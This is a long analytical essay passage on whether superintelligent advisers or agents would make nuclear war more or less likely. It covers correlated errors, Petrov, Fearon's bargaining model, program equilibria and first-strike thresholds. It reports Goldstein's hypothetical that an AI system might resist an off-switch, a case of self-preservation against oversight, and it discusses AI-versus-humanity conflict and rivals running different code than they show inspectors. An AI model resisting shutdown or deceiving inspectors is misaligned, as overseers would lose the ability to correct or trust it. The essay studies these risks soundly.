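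Suppose a system wrongly accepts one false alarm in 100. If three systems err independently, all three will accept the same false alarm only once in a million times (0.01³). If they are identical copies that process the same data in the same way, they will all accept it once in 100 times, so the second and third copies add no protection. If a tenth of each system's errors come from a flaw that all three share, they will be wrong together about once in 1,000 times, a thousand times more often than if their errors were independent.

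Building systems separately gives only limited protection against shared errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs were generally reliable, but they failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard inputs. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

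Much of the record of nuclear history is secret, as Zatsepina points out, so AI systems may learn from the same incomplete set of crises without any sign of what is missing. Two rival states that trained their systems on the public part of that record might therefore misread the same event at the same time.

Copies are easier to correct than a human staff. When engineers find a flaw in one, they can fix it in all of them, whereas an air force has to retrain thousands of officers, who may forget what they learned. But every copy keeps the flaw until someone finds it. Boeing put the same flight-control software in every 737 MAX, and two airliners crashed within five months before regulators grounded the fleet.

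A perfect reasoner and its copies would make no errors of logic, but they would all draw the same conclusion from the same misleading data. Their agreement would therefore be no evidence that the data were sound. A second radar of a different design would be a better check on the data than a second copy of the reasoner.

### The value of disobedience

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues that people have kept the peace by departing from procedure, and that machines would not do so. His article "Salvific User Error" appeared in *Survival 68.2* (April–May 2026). According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, Orlando draws on early deterrence theorists, including Thomas Schelling and Bernard Brodie, for the idea that deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to reconsider. Doubt, fear and caution make people pause, even though they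 look like defects in an operator. AI, in his view, copes badly with situations outside its procedures and is poor at noticing its own mistakes. He would use it to analyse intelligence and make equipment more reliable, but keep it out of the decision to launch.

Orlando's main historical examples are the Thule alarm of 1960 and Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983. Thule supports him only weakly, since the officers who noticed that the launch and impact points were missing were doing their job. Petrov is a better example, since he was instructed to report the alarm, and Chatham House says he was officially reprimanded for not following protocol. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the alarm, though they could have waited for the ground radars.

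A perfect reasoner would have doubted the alarm at least as firmly as Petrov did, and would not have needed courage to do so. Petrov doubted it because the system was new and reported only five missiles, and a machine could weigh both facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, that the system would detect 90% of real attacks, and that it gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. In 100 million such nights there would be 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so an alarm would have a 0.9% chance of being real. If only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would look that small, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,600.

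The same arithmetic is less reassuring in a severe crisis. If there were already a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that night, based on the evidence, an alarm would have about a 90% chance of being real. Seeing only five missiles would lower that to about 15%, which is still frightening. A human officer might refuse to believe the alarm anyway, out of horror at what would follow. Orlando's argument is strongest here, because that refusal would not come from better reasoning, and a machine would refuse only if its makers had given it a similar reluctance.

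Some of his evidence about AI is out of date. He argues that machines fail at CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and that GPT-4, a model from 2023, can't explain its thinking. Plesner and colleagues reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their program solved all of Google's picture puzzles. Neither example shows much about a superintelligence. But a government might not want a warning system that used its own judgement. Military organisations value machines that follow the procedure every time, and a very intelligent system ordered to report every alarm would have reported the one Petrov judged to be false. Permission to disobey would let it reject a false alarm but also disregard a president's order to wait.

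## Would perfectly rational rivals ever go to war?

Suppose all the failures described so far disappeared. Radar readings would be accurate, orders would reach submarines, and whoever decides on each side, whether a president with an AI adviser or an AI system acting for itself, would draw the right conclusions from the evidence. Some writers on superintelligence think war would then disappear too. They argue that because war wastes resources, two sufficiently rational rivals would work out who would probably win, divide the stakes accordingly, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. On this view, if they did fight, at least one must have been wrong about its chances. Some add that AI systems could agree to simulate the war and accept the result, or even merge into a single system that pursued both sets of goals.

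Sceptics reply that a rival can reason well and still lie or break its word. A side that can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength has a reason to do so, and a side that grows stronger has a reason to reopen the deal. Political scientists have studied the same problem between human governments for decades, and the model many of them use supports part of the optimistic claim.

### Why a deal should beat war

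The model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He thought most explanations of war were incomplete because they explained why a state might expect to gain by fighting, but not why the two sides failed to find a settlement they both would have preferred.

Suppose Northland and Southland both claim a province, and the whole province is worth 1 to each of them. Northland would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1. The expected value of war is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for Northland and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for Southland. Northland does better than war with any share above 0.5. Southland does better with any share above 0.3, which means Northland's share must be less than 0.7. Any division that gives Northland between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both of them than fighting.

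In general, if Northland's chance of winning is w, its cost of fighting is n and Southland's is s, the bargaining range runs from w − n to w + s. Its width is the sum of the two costs, n + s. A change in the military balance moves the range up or down but does not close it. Even a state that is very likely to lose has something to offer, because it can save its rival the cost of fighting.

The costs in the model are relative to the value of the stakes. In a full nuclear war they might be 5 for each side instead of 0.1, so giving up the whole province would be better than fighting. By this arithmetic, no rational state would start a war over a province if it expected devastating retaliation. The danger is greater when one side thinks it can win with little damage to itself, for example by destroying the other's missiles in their silos.

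Fearon's result depends on treating each side as a single decision-maker, although real leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and taxpayers suffer the losses. It also depends on neither side liking to gamble for its own sake. A leader who would rather have an even chance of winning the whole province than be certain of half might refuse every division of it. Fearon thought such leaders were rare and named Hitler as a possible example, but an AI system might acquire the same preference in training. Even two rivals who liked gambling would do better to toss a coin for the province than to fight for it, because a coin toss offers the same gamble without the destruction.

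The model also requires stakes that the two sides can divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a coin toss to a war, but neither can be sure that the loser will accept the result.

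### Secrets and bluffs

Northland and Southland will find a division they both prefer to war only if they roughly agree on how likely each is to win. Suppose Northland has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, while Southland, which doesn't know about it, puts Northland's chance at 0.5. Northland now wants at least 0.7 of the province, but Southland will concede at most 0.6, so there is no division both would accept.

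Fearon held that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information, meaning what one side knows about its strength or resolve and the other cannot verify. This standard is stricter than Jervis's, which let sensible people read the same evidence differently. But private information alone doesn't explain a war either, because Northland could reveal the weapon and Southland would then raise its offer. Fearon's explanation is that each side often has a reason to hide what it knows or lie about it.

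He gives the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped the Russians defeat it.

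Rivals also cannot easily check each other's resolve. Suppose the odds are the original 0.6, and Northland thinks there is a 60% chance that Southland is reluctant to fight, with a cost of war of 0.3, and a 40% chance that it is determined, with a cost of 0.1. If Northland demands 0.7 of the province, Southland accepts in either case. If Northland demands 0.9, a reluctant Southland still accepts, but a determined one fights, and war is worth 0.5 to Northland. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average, compared with 0.7 for the safe one. A perfectly rational Northland demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% chance of war, even though the two sides agree on the odds of winning.

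Southland would say it was determined whether or not it was, so Northland learns nothing from the statement. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state may have to do something it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising its army. Mobilisation is convincing partly because it makes war more likely, so a rational state may risk war just to show that it is serious.

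AI gives rivals new things to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's model to a race for superintelligence. The essay notes that satellites can photograph tanks and help analysts estimate a data centre's capacity, but cannot reveal which algorithms are running inside. Spies in the rival's leading AI project might find out, though this would be harder if developers kept their best models for internal use.

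The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sees the same difficulty in a conflict between people and AI systems. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of military victory, and no earlier war of this kind can serve as a guide. He considers only AI with roughly human levels of power. He thinks the bargaining model is of little use when one side is vastly stronger, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills.

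### When striking first pays

Rational rivals can go to war even without private information. Suppose Northland and Southland know everything about each other, but each can raise its chance of winning by 0.15 by striking first. Northland wins with a probability of 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if Southland does. A surprise attack is now worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to Northland, so it needs at least 0.65 of the province to keep the peace. Southland wins with a probability of 0.55 if it strikes first, so an attack is worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to it. It will therefore concede at most 0.55 of the province, which is less than Northland will accept.

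They would still both prefer a peaceful division to war. If they split the province 0.6 to 0.4 peacefully, each would have 0.1 more than it could expect from a war in which both attacked at the same time. But each could gain another 0.05 by breaking the deal with a surprise attack, and no court or police force could stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

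Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Two merchants have a reason to be honest because either can retaliate in the next transaction if cheated, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

With the original odds and costs, the deal survives a small advantage from striking first but not a large one:

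| Added chance of winning from striking first | Northland needs at least | Southland concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | A range of 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | A range of 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | One exact division |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.55 | None |

Northland's chance of winning is f if it strikes first and g if Southland does. In general, no peaceful division can hold when f − g is greater than n + s, the sum of the two costs. In the last row of the table, f − g is 0.30 and n + s is only 0.20.

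Since f and g are probabilities, the gap between them is at most 1. So if the costs of war add up to more than 1, some deal is still possible even when striking first turns certain defeat into certain victory. Submarines that survive a first strike help keep the attacker's costs that high.

Fearon doubted that this problem often starts wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that attacking first brought large advantages, but they had kept the peace for years with the same weapons. He thought such advantages were more likely to narrow the range of possible deals, which raises the chance that a bluff or a misjudgement ends in war. Fear of a surprise attack can add to the danger, but in the example the deal fails even if both sides know each other's intentions perfectly.

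### When one side is growing stronger

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. This expected decline doesn't explain the attack by itself, since the rising state could offer concessions in return for being left alone. But the rising state would have little reason to honour them once it was strong.

Suppose the province is worth 1 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps it for both. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. Northland has a 0.3 chance of winning this year, but a new technology will raise that to 0.9 next year. By then Southland would gain nothing from fighting (0.1 − 0.1 = 0), so Northland could demand the whole province. The most Northland can give Southland to keep the peace is therefore the whole province this year and nothing next year, a total of 1. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1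 = 1.3 to Southland, so Southland attacks.

Both states would have been better off if Northland had given Southland 0.7 of the province in each year. Southland would have received 1.4 and Northland 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But Southland knows that Northland could take everything next year. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, and need not fear an attack.

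A smaller jump in power would leave room for a deal. If Northland's chance were going to rise only to 0.5, Southland could still insist on 0.4 of the province next year. Northland could then buy peace by giving up slightly more than 0.9 of the province this year, and would still do better than in a war. Goldstein, citing later work by Fearon, similarly argues that gradual changes in power leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones. He worries about AI because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and because AI systems that improve themselves could become stronger very quickly.

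Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. Goldstein sees a parallel in a dispute over whether people should be able to switch off a powerful AI system. If the system agreed to an off-switch, it would be weaker in every later dispute, so it might resist even when the other terms were attractive.

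A race for superintelligence could produce a larger shift than any of these. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others. With that advantage, it could break its promises and no other country could punish it. Rivals might be happy to let it build the system if it could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave them alone. Without such a guarantee, they would have a reason to attack before it finished.

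*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed using this motive to keep the peace through an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In a defence of the proposal, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argue that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone recommends it. They want states to make those threats more orderly by telling each other which activities would provoke sabotage, starting with milder measures, and allowing inspections. Their main example of an activity worth stopping is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground and most AI companies have weak security.

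They call this preemption, but it is closer to preventive attack, since the sabotaging state does not have to believe its rival is about to strike. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage itself is meant to stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a serious criticism from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. A state loses its project whether it gives up in response to the threat of sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat gives the state little reason to stop. A state that expected sabotage to succeed nine times in ten would still have a one-in-ten chance of building a superintelligence if it continued, and no chance if it gave up.

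Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful against such a state. It would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods. If it rejected every demand for inspection, its rivals would learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences when facing that much resistance.

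They make a good case that sabotage could delay a project, but a weaker one that the threat of sabotage would persuade a government to abandon it. Delay helps if states use the time to set up inspections that make promises easier to check. Otherwise the declining state faces the same choice a few months later, perhaps against a better-protected target. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

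### What better reasoning would repair

Superintelligent advisers could remove some causes of war. If disagreements about military strength came mainly from private information, a rational leader whose rival refused to back down should infer that the rival may be stronger than expected. Fearon wrote that he did not know of a single clear case of leaders reasoning this way about their chances of winning. He suggested that ordinary limits on human reasoning might explain more of these disagreements than private information does. If he is right, an adviser that drew this inference could prevent some wars.

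Better reasoning would help less with bluffing, because a rival with an equally capable adviser would also bluff better. Simulating the war would not solve this either, because both sides would have to enter the true numbers, and each would still have the same reasons to hide or exaggerate them. Commitment problems are even harder to solve, since they arise even when the two sides understand each other perfectly. In the first-strike and rising-power examples, a more intelligent Southland would only see more clearly that it should attack.

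AI systems acting as the rivals might have better remedies than governments do. Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni call a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. A greater ability to prove facts and keep promises could prevent many such conflicts. But some AI systems might fight before they had developed it, because early in a race it could be risky to spend resources on becoming transparent or to be the first to expose oneself. Basic limits on computation may also restrict what AI systems can prove or promise. Neither proof nor promises would help with spiteful systems, since their conflicts might not be costly in this sense.

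### Agents that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied a form of commitment that people cannot use. Each side lets a program act for it, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. When neither side could do better by switching to a different program, researchers call the result a program equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the term to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

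In the first-strike example, Northland and Southland could agree on a division of 0.6 to 0.4 and each hand its weapons to a program that holds fire if the other program's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. If Northland secretly wrote a program that always attacked, Southland's program would detect the difference and attack at the same time. Northland would then expect 0.5 from the war instead of the 0.65 it hoped to get by surprise, so it does better to use the agreed program and keep its 0.6. Southland can make the same calculation and keep its 0.4.

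Under this rule, two peaceful programs would attack each other if their code differed by even one character. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible version in 2019. With a small probability, say 1%, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. If both sides use this rule, each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on. The 1% chance arises again at each step, so eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without looking. The program simulating it copies that choice, and so does every program above it in the chain. The drawback is that the program would still cooperate 1% of the time with a rival that always attacked.

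DiGiovanni and Clifton extended these ideas to private information. In their example, one country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival could prove its strength by letting inspectors in. In many such situations, a strong country will want to show its strength, so everyone will take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But here the inspectors would also learn which of two places is the rival's weak point.

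Suppose the first country would gain 0.2 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 0.3 from an attack on the wrong one. With an even chance of guessing right, it would lose 0.05 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong country may therefore refuse to admit inspectors, which can lead to a war that honest information would have prevented.

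DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which the strong country reveals its secret only if it can see from the other side's program that the other side will honour the agreed deal and not exploit what it learns. They proved that with such programs, any feasible outcome can be stable if it gives every party at least as much as that party could secure while the others tried to punish it, including outcomes in which nothing is wasted on fighting.

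The theorem shows what would be possible between ideally transparent agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the abilities it requires. The theorem also does not determine which of the many possible deals the parties will choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group where both worked, warns that rivals able to make binding commitments could lock in incompatible demands.

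### Is it the code that runs?

A rival could show one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem, and their proof does not solve it. Northland might give Southland unlimited time to inspect a peaceful AI system while a modified copy controlled the missiles. A digital signature could prove that Northland had sent the file, but not that the command centre was running it. Even inspecting the command centre would not rule out another copy elsewhere that could take over on a signal.

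Sharing the code may also expose an AI system's secrets to its rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both systems in a secure box, where they can examine each other but cannot act on the outside world. The box would report only what the two sides had agreed to reveal, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Both sides would have to trust the box, and would still need to know that the copies inside matched the systems outside. If the systems were trained separately, they might also be unable to understand the commitments in each other's neural networks.

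The rivals could instead build a new system together, with both watching, and give it control of their weapons. Each would then know what code the system was running, but not whether the other had handed over all its weapons. Superintelligence would help inspectors find hidden weapons and duplicate systems, but it would also help rivals hide them. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

States that rely on AI only for advice would face a further difficulty, because rivals cannot inspect a president's reasoning as they could a program's source code. A government could let rivals inspect its AI adviser and then ignore what it recommends, or lose an election to a party that opposed the deal. To use a program equilibrium, the government would have to let the program control its weapons, and four of the nuclear powers have publicly ruled that out for key decisions.

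An inspection can be useful without proving everything. In the first-strike example, a deal becomes possible once the advantage of striking first falls below 0.10. Southland's inspectors might be unable to read Northland's intentions but still make a surprise attack harder to prepare, so that striking first adds only 0.08 to Northland's chance of winning. If Northland's inspectors did the same in Southland, any division that gave Northland between 0.58 and 0.62 would hold.

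## When is striking first the rational choice?

In the bargaining model, no peaceful division can hold if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Between nuclear powers, the size of that advantage depends mostly on what weapons they have and where they keep them. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued that a state deters an attack only with the weapons that would survive it. He called it a dangerous mistake to assume, as many Western commentators did in the late 1950s, that an attack by either side would be suicidal because both had hydrogen bombs.

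### Weapons that invite attack

The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were far apart, in shelters that could survive anything except being inside the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the missiles aimed at it.

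He listed six hurdles that a force must clear if it is to retaliate:

| The force must | An example of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Operate for years in peacetime, affordably and without accidents | Keeping armed bombers in the air is expensive and makes accidents more likely |
| Survive the attack | A missile costing about $16 million might destroy an unprotected bomber squadron costing about $500 million |
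| Make the decision to retaliate and communicate it | An attacker can jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres |
| Reach enemy territory | Many bombers need tanker aircraft or bases near the target |
| Get past fighters and missile defences | Small missiles carry fewer decoys |
| Destroy the target despite shelters | Five weapons might kill half of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but strong shelters could raise the number needed to about 60 |

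A force has to clear all six hurdles. If 80% of what reached each hurdle got past it, only 26% of the force would complete the mission (0.8⁶). If only 1% survived the attack and the other five rates stayed at 80%, about 0.3% would complete it. Even perfect crews and bombs could not raise that above 1%.

By 1953 Wohlstetter was briefing the Air Force on the second hurdle, using a RAND study of where to base its bombers. Most of them could not reach Soviet targets and return without using bases overseas. But the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power to those closer bases as to bases in the United States, and with far less warning. In the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many of the bombers home and use the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling, especially on the way back. An attack on a base used for the return flight would come too late to stop the bomber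 from retaliating.

By 1958 the United States was planning to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, apparently without bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles could be used in a surprise attack but would probably not survive one. Wohlstetter warned that weapons of this kind would "tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

### The threshold for attack

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned this reasoning into arithmetic. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, compared three outcomes for a state: there is no war, it strikes first, or its rival does. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of being attacked at which striking and waiting are equally good. In terms of losses, it is

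(loss from striking first − loss if there is no war) ÷ (loss from being struck first − loss if there is no war).

Suppose Northland loses nothing if there is no war, 40 if it strikes first and 100 if Southland does. Striking first is rational for Northland once the chance of a Southland attack exceeds 40%. If Northland would lose only 5 by striking first, the threshold drops to 5%.

As in the earlier submarine example, the threshold depends on how much of Southland's force would survive to retaliate, not on how well Northland reasons. A 5% threshold is dangerous because warning systems regularly produce ambiguous signals. When the alarm in the earlier example showed five missiles during a severe crisis, a perfect reasoner put the chance of a real attack at about 15%. It would wait if its threshold were 40% but launch if it were 5%.

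Southland can therefore protect itself by hiding or hardening its own missiles, which raises Northland's threshold. Adding weapons that can only be used in a first strike lowers it. Ellsberg applied this to the missiles in Europe, which would barely reduce what the Soviet Union could achieve by a surprise attack but would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviets. In the example, if the loss from being struck first were 200 instead of 100, and the loss from striking first were still 40, the threshold would fall from 40% to 20%.

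The threshold also falls when peace looks bad. Wohlstetter thought that Soviet leaders might face defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, and consider a surprise attack the smaller risk. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If continued peace would mean a loss of 20 for Northland, its threshold drops from 40% to 25% (20 ÷ 80). If the loss would be 40, attacking is no worse for Northland than waiting, even if it is certain that Southland will not attack.

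### Can fear feed on itself?

So far Northland has treated the chance of an attack as a fixed number. But Southland is making the same calculation, and its chance of attacking depends partly on what it expects Northland to do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates the problem with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, and the man may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Each additional layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire.

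Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could be trapped in this way. In his first model, each side values no war at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake, and both sides know that chance.

If the chance of a mistake is 20% on each side, a policy of waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The better choice switches at 50%. Below that point, layers of suspicion give neither side a further reason to attack, because each can see that the risk of a mistake is too small to make the other attack in self-defence, and that the other can see this too. Schelling concluded that either one side has an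 objective reason to attack or both abstain.

A small daily risk can still add up over a long crisis. Suppose the chance of a mistaken attack by Southland is 1% a day and the crisis will last 60 days. The total risk is then about 45%, so if Northland's threshold is 40%, it would do better to attack on the first day than to wait. If its threshold were 5%, the same would be true in a crisis of only six days.

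The reassuring result also depends on both sides knowing the basic risks. Suppose instead that Northland and Southland each know their own losses but not the other's. To an outsider, each could be any one of 100 equally likely governments, with different thresholds:

| Governments | When they attack | Chance of an attack once they are included |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Always, because they want war | 6% |
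| 10 | If the danger is above 5% | 16% |
| 15 | If the danger is above 15% | 31% |
| 20 | If the danger is above 30% | 51% |
| 49 | If the danger is above 60% | Still 51%, since these wait |

The six aggressive governments create enough danger to make the next ten attack in self-defence, which makes the danger high enough for the next group, and so on. Each side ends up with a 51% chance of attacking, and the chance of war is about 76%, although 94 of the 100 possible governments on each side would rather have peace and none of them has made a mistake. If the ten with the lowest thresholds had faced a rival with well-protected forces, and so had thresholds of 40%, each side's chance of attacking would have stayed at 6% and the chance of war would have been about 12%.

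Schelling found that warning systems can also make rational fear grow. Setting an alarm to respond to weaker evidence makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to raise a false alarm. When the danger rises, a rational state makes its alarm more sensitive. That increases the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to make its own alarm more sensitive.

In Schelling's model, each side's risk of attacking raises the other's, much as one person's spending becomes another's income. Suppose that each side's risk of a mistaken attack is 2% plus half of the other side's risk. The risk on each side rises from 2% to 3%, then to 3.5%, and settles at 4%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, it settles at 20%. Neither figure would lead to a deliberate attack if the threshold were 40%, but the 20% risk would if the threshold were 5%.

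Both sides would be safer if they agreed to use less sensitive alarms. But such an agreement would be hard to verify, because inspecting a radar doesn't reveal how much evidence its owner will demand in an emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

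### The option to back down

A state that fears an attack can strike, wait or concede. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, accepted that a preemptive attack might look like the least bad option if striking first brought an advantage and war seemed likely enough. But he identified four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable despite first-strike advantages, meaning that the probability of nuclear war is zero. The option to back down is central to this result.

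Suppose Northland would lose 30 by giving in to Southland's demands, 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. If Northland thinks there is a 45% chance that Southland will attack, waiting has an expected loss of 45. Striking first is better than waiting, but giving in is better than either. A preemptive attack is therefore rational only if an attack by the other side is likely enough to make waiting worse than striking, and giving in is also worse than striking.

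Conceding might be worse if the demands threatened the government's survival. It might also fail to prevent the attack if Southland didn't receive the message in time or thought it was a trick. In the example, Northland should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked after conceding is more than about 14%. Vulnerable weapons also make conceding less attractive. If striking first meant a loss of only 5, Northland would concede only if it would lose less than that by meeting the demands.

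The result is also weaker with more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, complete stability is still certain if each would strike only when the chance of war was above (M − 1)/M. This threshold is two-thirds for three powers and about 89% for nine, the number of nuclear powers today. A crisis among states with lower thresholds might still end peacefully, but the model no longer rules out war.

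### What if the rivals could predict each other?

Perfect rationality would remove some of these dangers, because a perfect reasoner would not shoot out of nervousness. The man facing the burglar may shoot because his hands are shaking, and Schelling showed that two nervous people can frighten each other into shooting even when neither has a good reason to.

This benefit is less certain for a state that uses AI only for advice. Schelling noted that a committee can behave like a nervous person even if every member is rational. The members have different thresholds, so more of them vote to attack as the danger rises, and the result may depend on who is present. An AI adviser might bring their estimates of the danger closer, but they could still disagree about how much damage is acceptable.

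Superintelligent rivals might do better by modelling each other, because each could see when the other did not intend to attack. In the example with 100 possible governments, if two of the 94 peaceful ones faced each other and both knew it, neither would have any reason to strike. A state that is not planning an attack therefore has a strong interest in letting its rival see this, as Schelling argued in support of inspections against surprise attack.

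However, accurate predictions can lead to war as well as peace. Suppose both sides have a threshold of 40%. If each predicts that the other will wait, both do best by waiting. If each predicts that the other will attack, it expects to lose 40 by striking first and 100 by waiting, so both attack. The predictions come true in either case. Schelling assumed that rational players would recognise peace as the best outcome for both and choose it. He called this a modest demand on their rationality, but admitted that it was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. Two systems with a long record of peaceful dealings would probably expect each other to wait, but two that first met in a crisis would have less evidence on which to base a prediction.

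The prediction may also be frightening and correct. If Northland can model Southland's whole command system, it may find a 6% chance that a false alarm will lead Southland to launch, a risk that a less capable Northland might have missed. If its threshold for striking first is 5%, a perfectly rational Northland would strike, even though it knew that Southland's leaders wanted peace.

Predictions can also go out of date. A peaceful rival usually intends to wait unless an attack seems likely, so a new alarm could change its intention within minutes. When the United States proposed in the 1950s that the two sides photograph each other's territory from the air, Wohlstetter objected that no equipment could "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet". A superintelligence might infer far more about a rival than aerial photographs would show, but the rival's missiles would still be ready to fire if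 its intentions changed. Protected forces give each side less reason to care whether its prediction is exactly right.

### When one side gets ahead

So far the two sides have had similar forces. If one of them developed much more capable AI first, its rival's weapons might become vulnerable while its own remained safe. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay posted on the forum LessWrong, compares this with an alternative history of the 1950s. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet forces became more varied. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to adjust. The danger, according to the essay, is that AI-driven military research could compress years or decades of progress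 into a period too short for rivals to adjust.

Suppose Northland gets ahead, so that it would lose only 5 by striking first, while Southland would still lose 90. If either would lose 100 by being struck first, Northland's threshold is 5% and Southland's is 90%. Southland knows that Northland now has little to lose by striking, and if it becomes more than 90% sure that an attack is coming, it will fire while it still can. Northland knows this, so if it believes there is even a 6% chance that Southland will reach that point, it should strike immediately. Both sides now have a reason to fear waiting, even though only Southland's forces are vulnerable.

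In quieter times Southland would have no reason to start a war it would lose, so Northland would have little to preempt. Northland's stronger motive would be preventive, because Southland might catch up in a few years. If Northland expected to lose more than 5 as a result, it would gain by attacking now, even if Southland posed no threat today. American presidents refused to start a preventive war in the early 1950s. That is encouraging evidence about human leaders, but it does not show that the calculation favoured peace, and a machine that counted only expected losses might have attacked.

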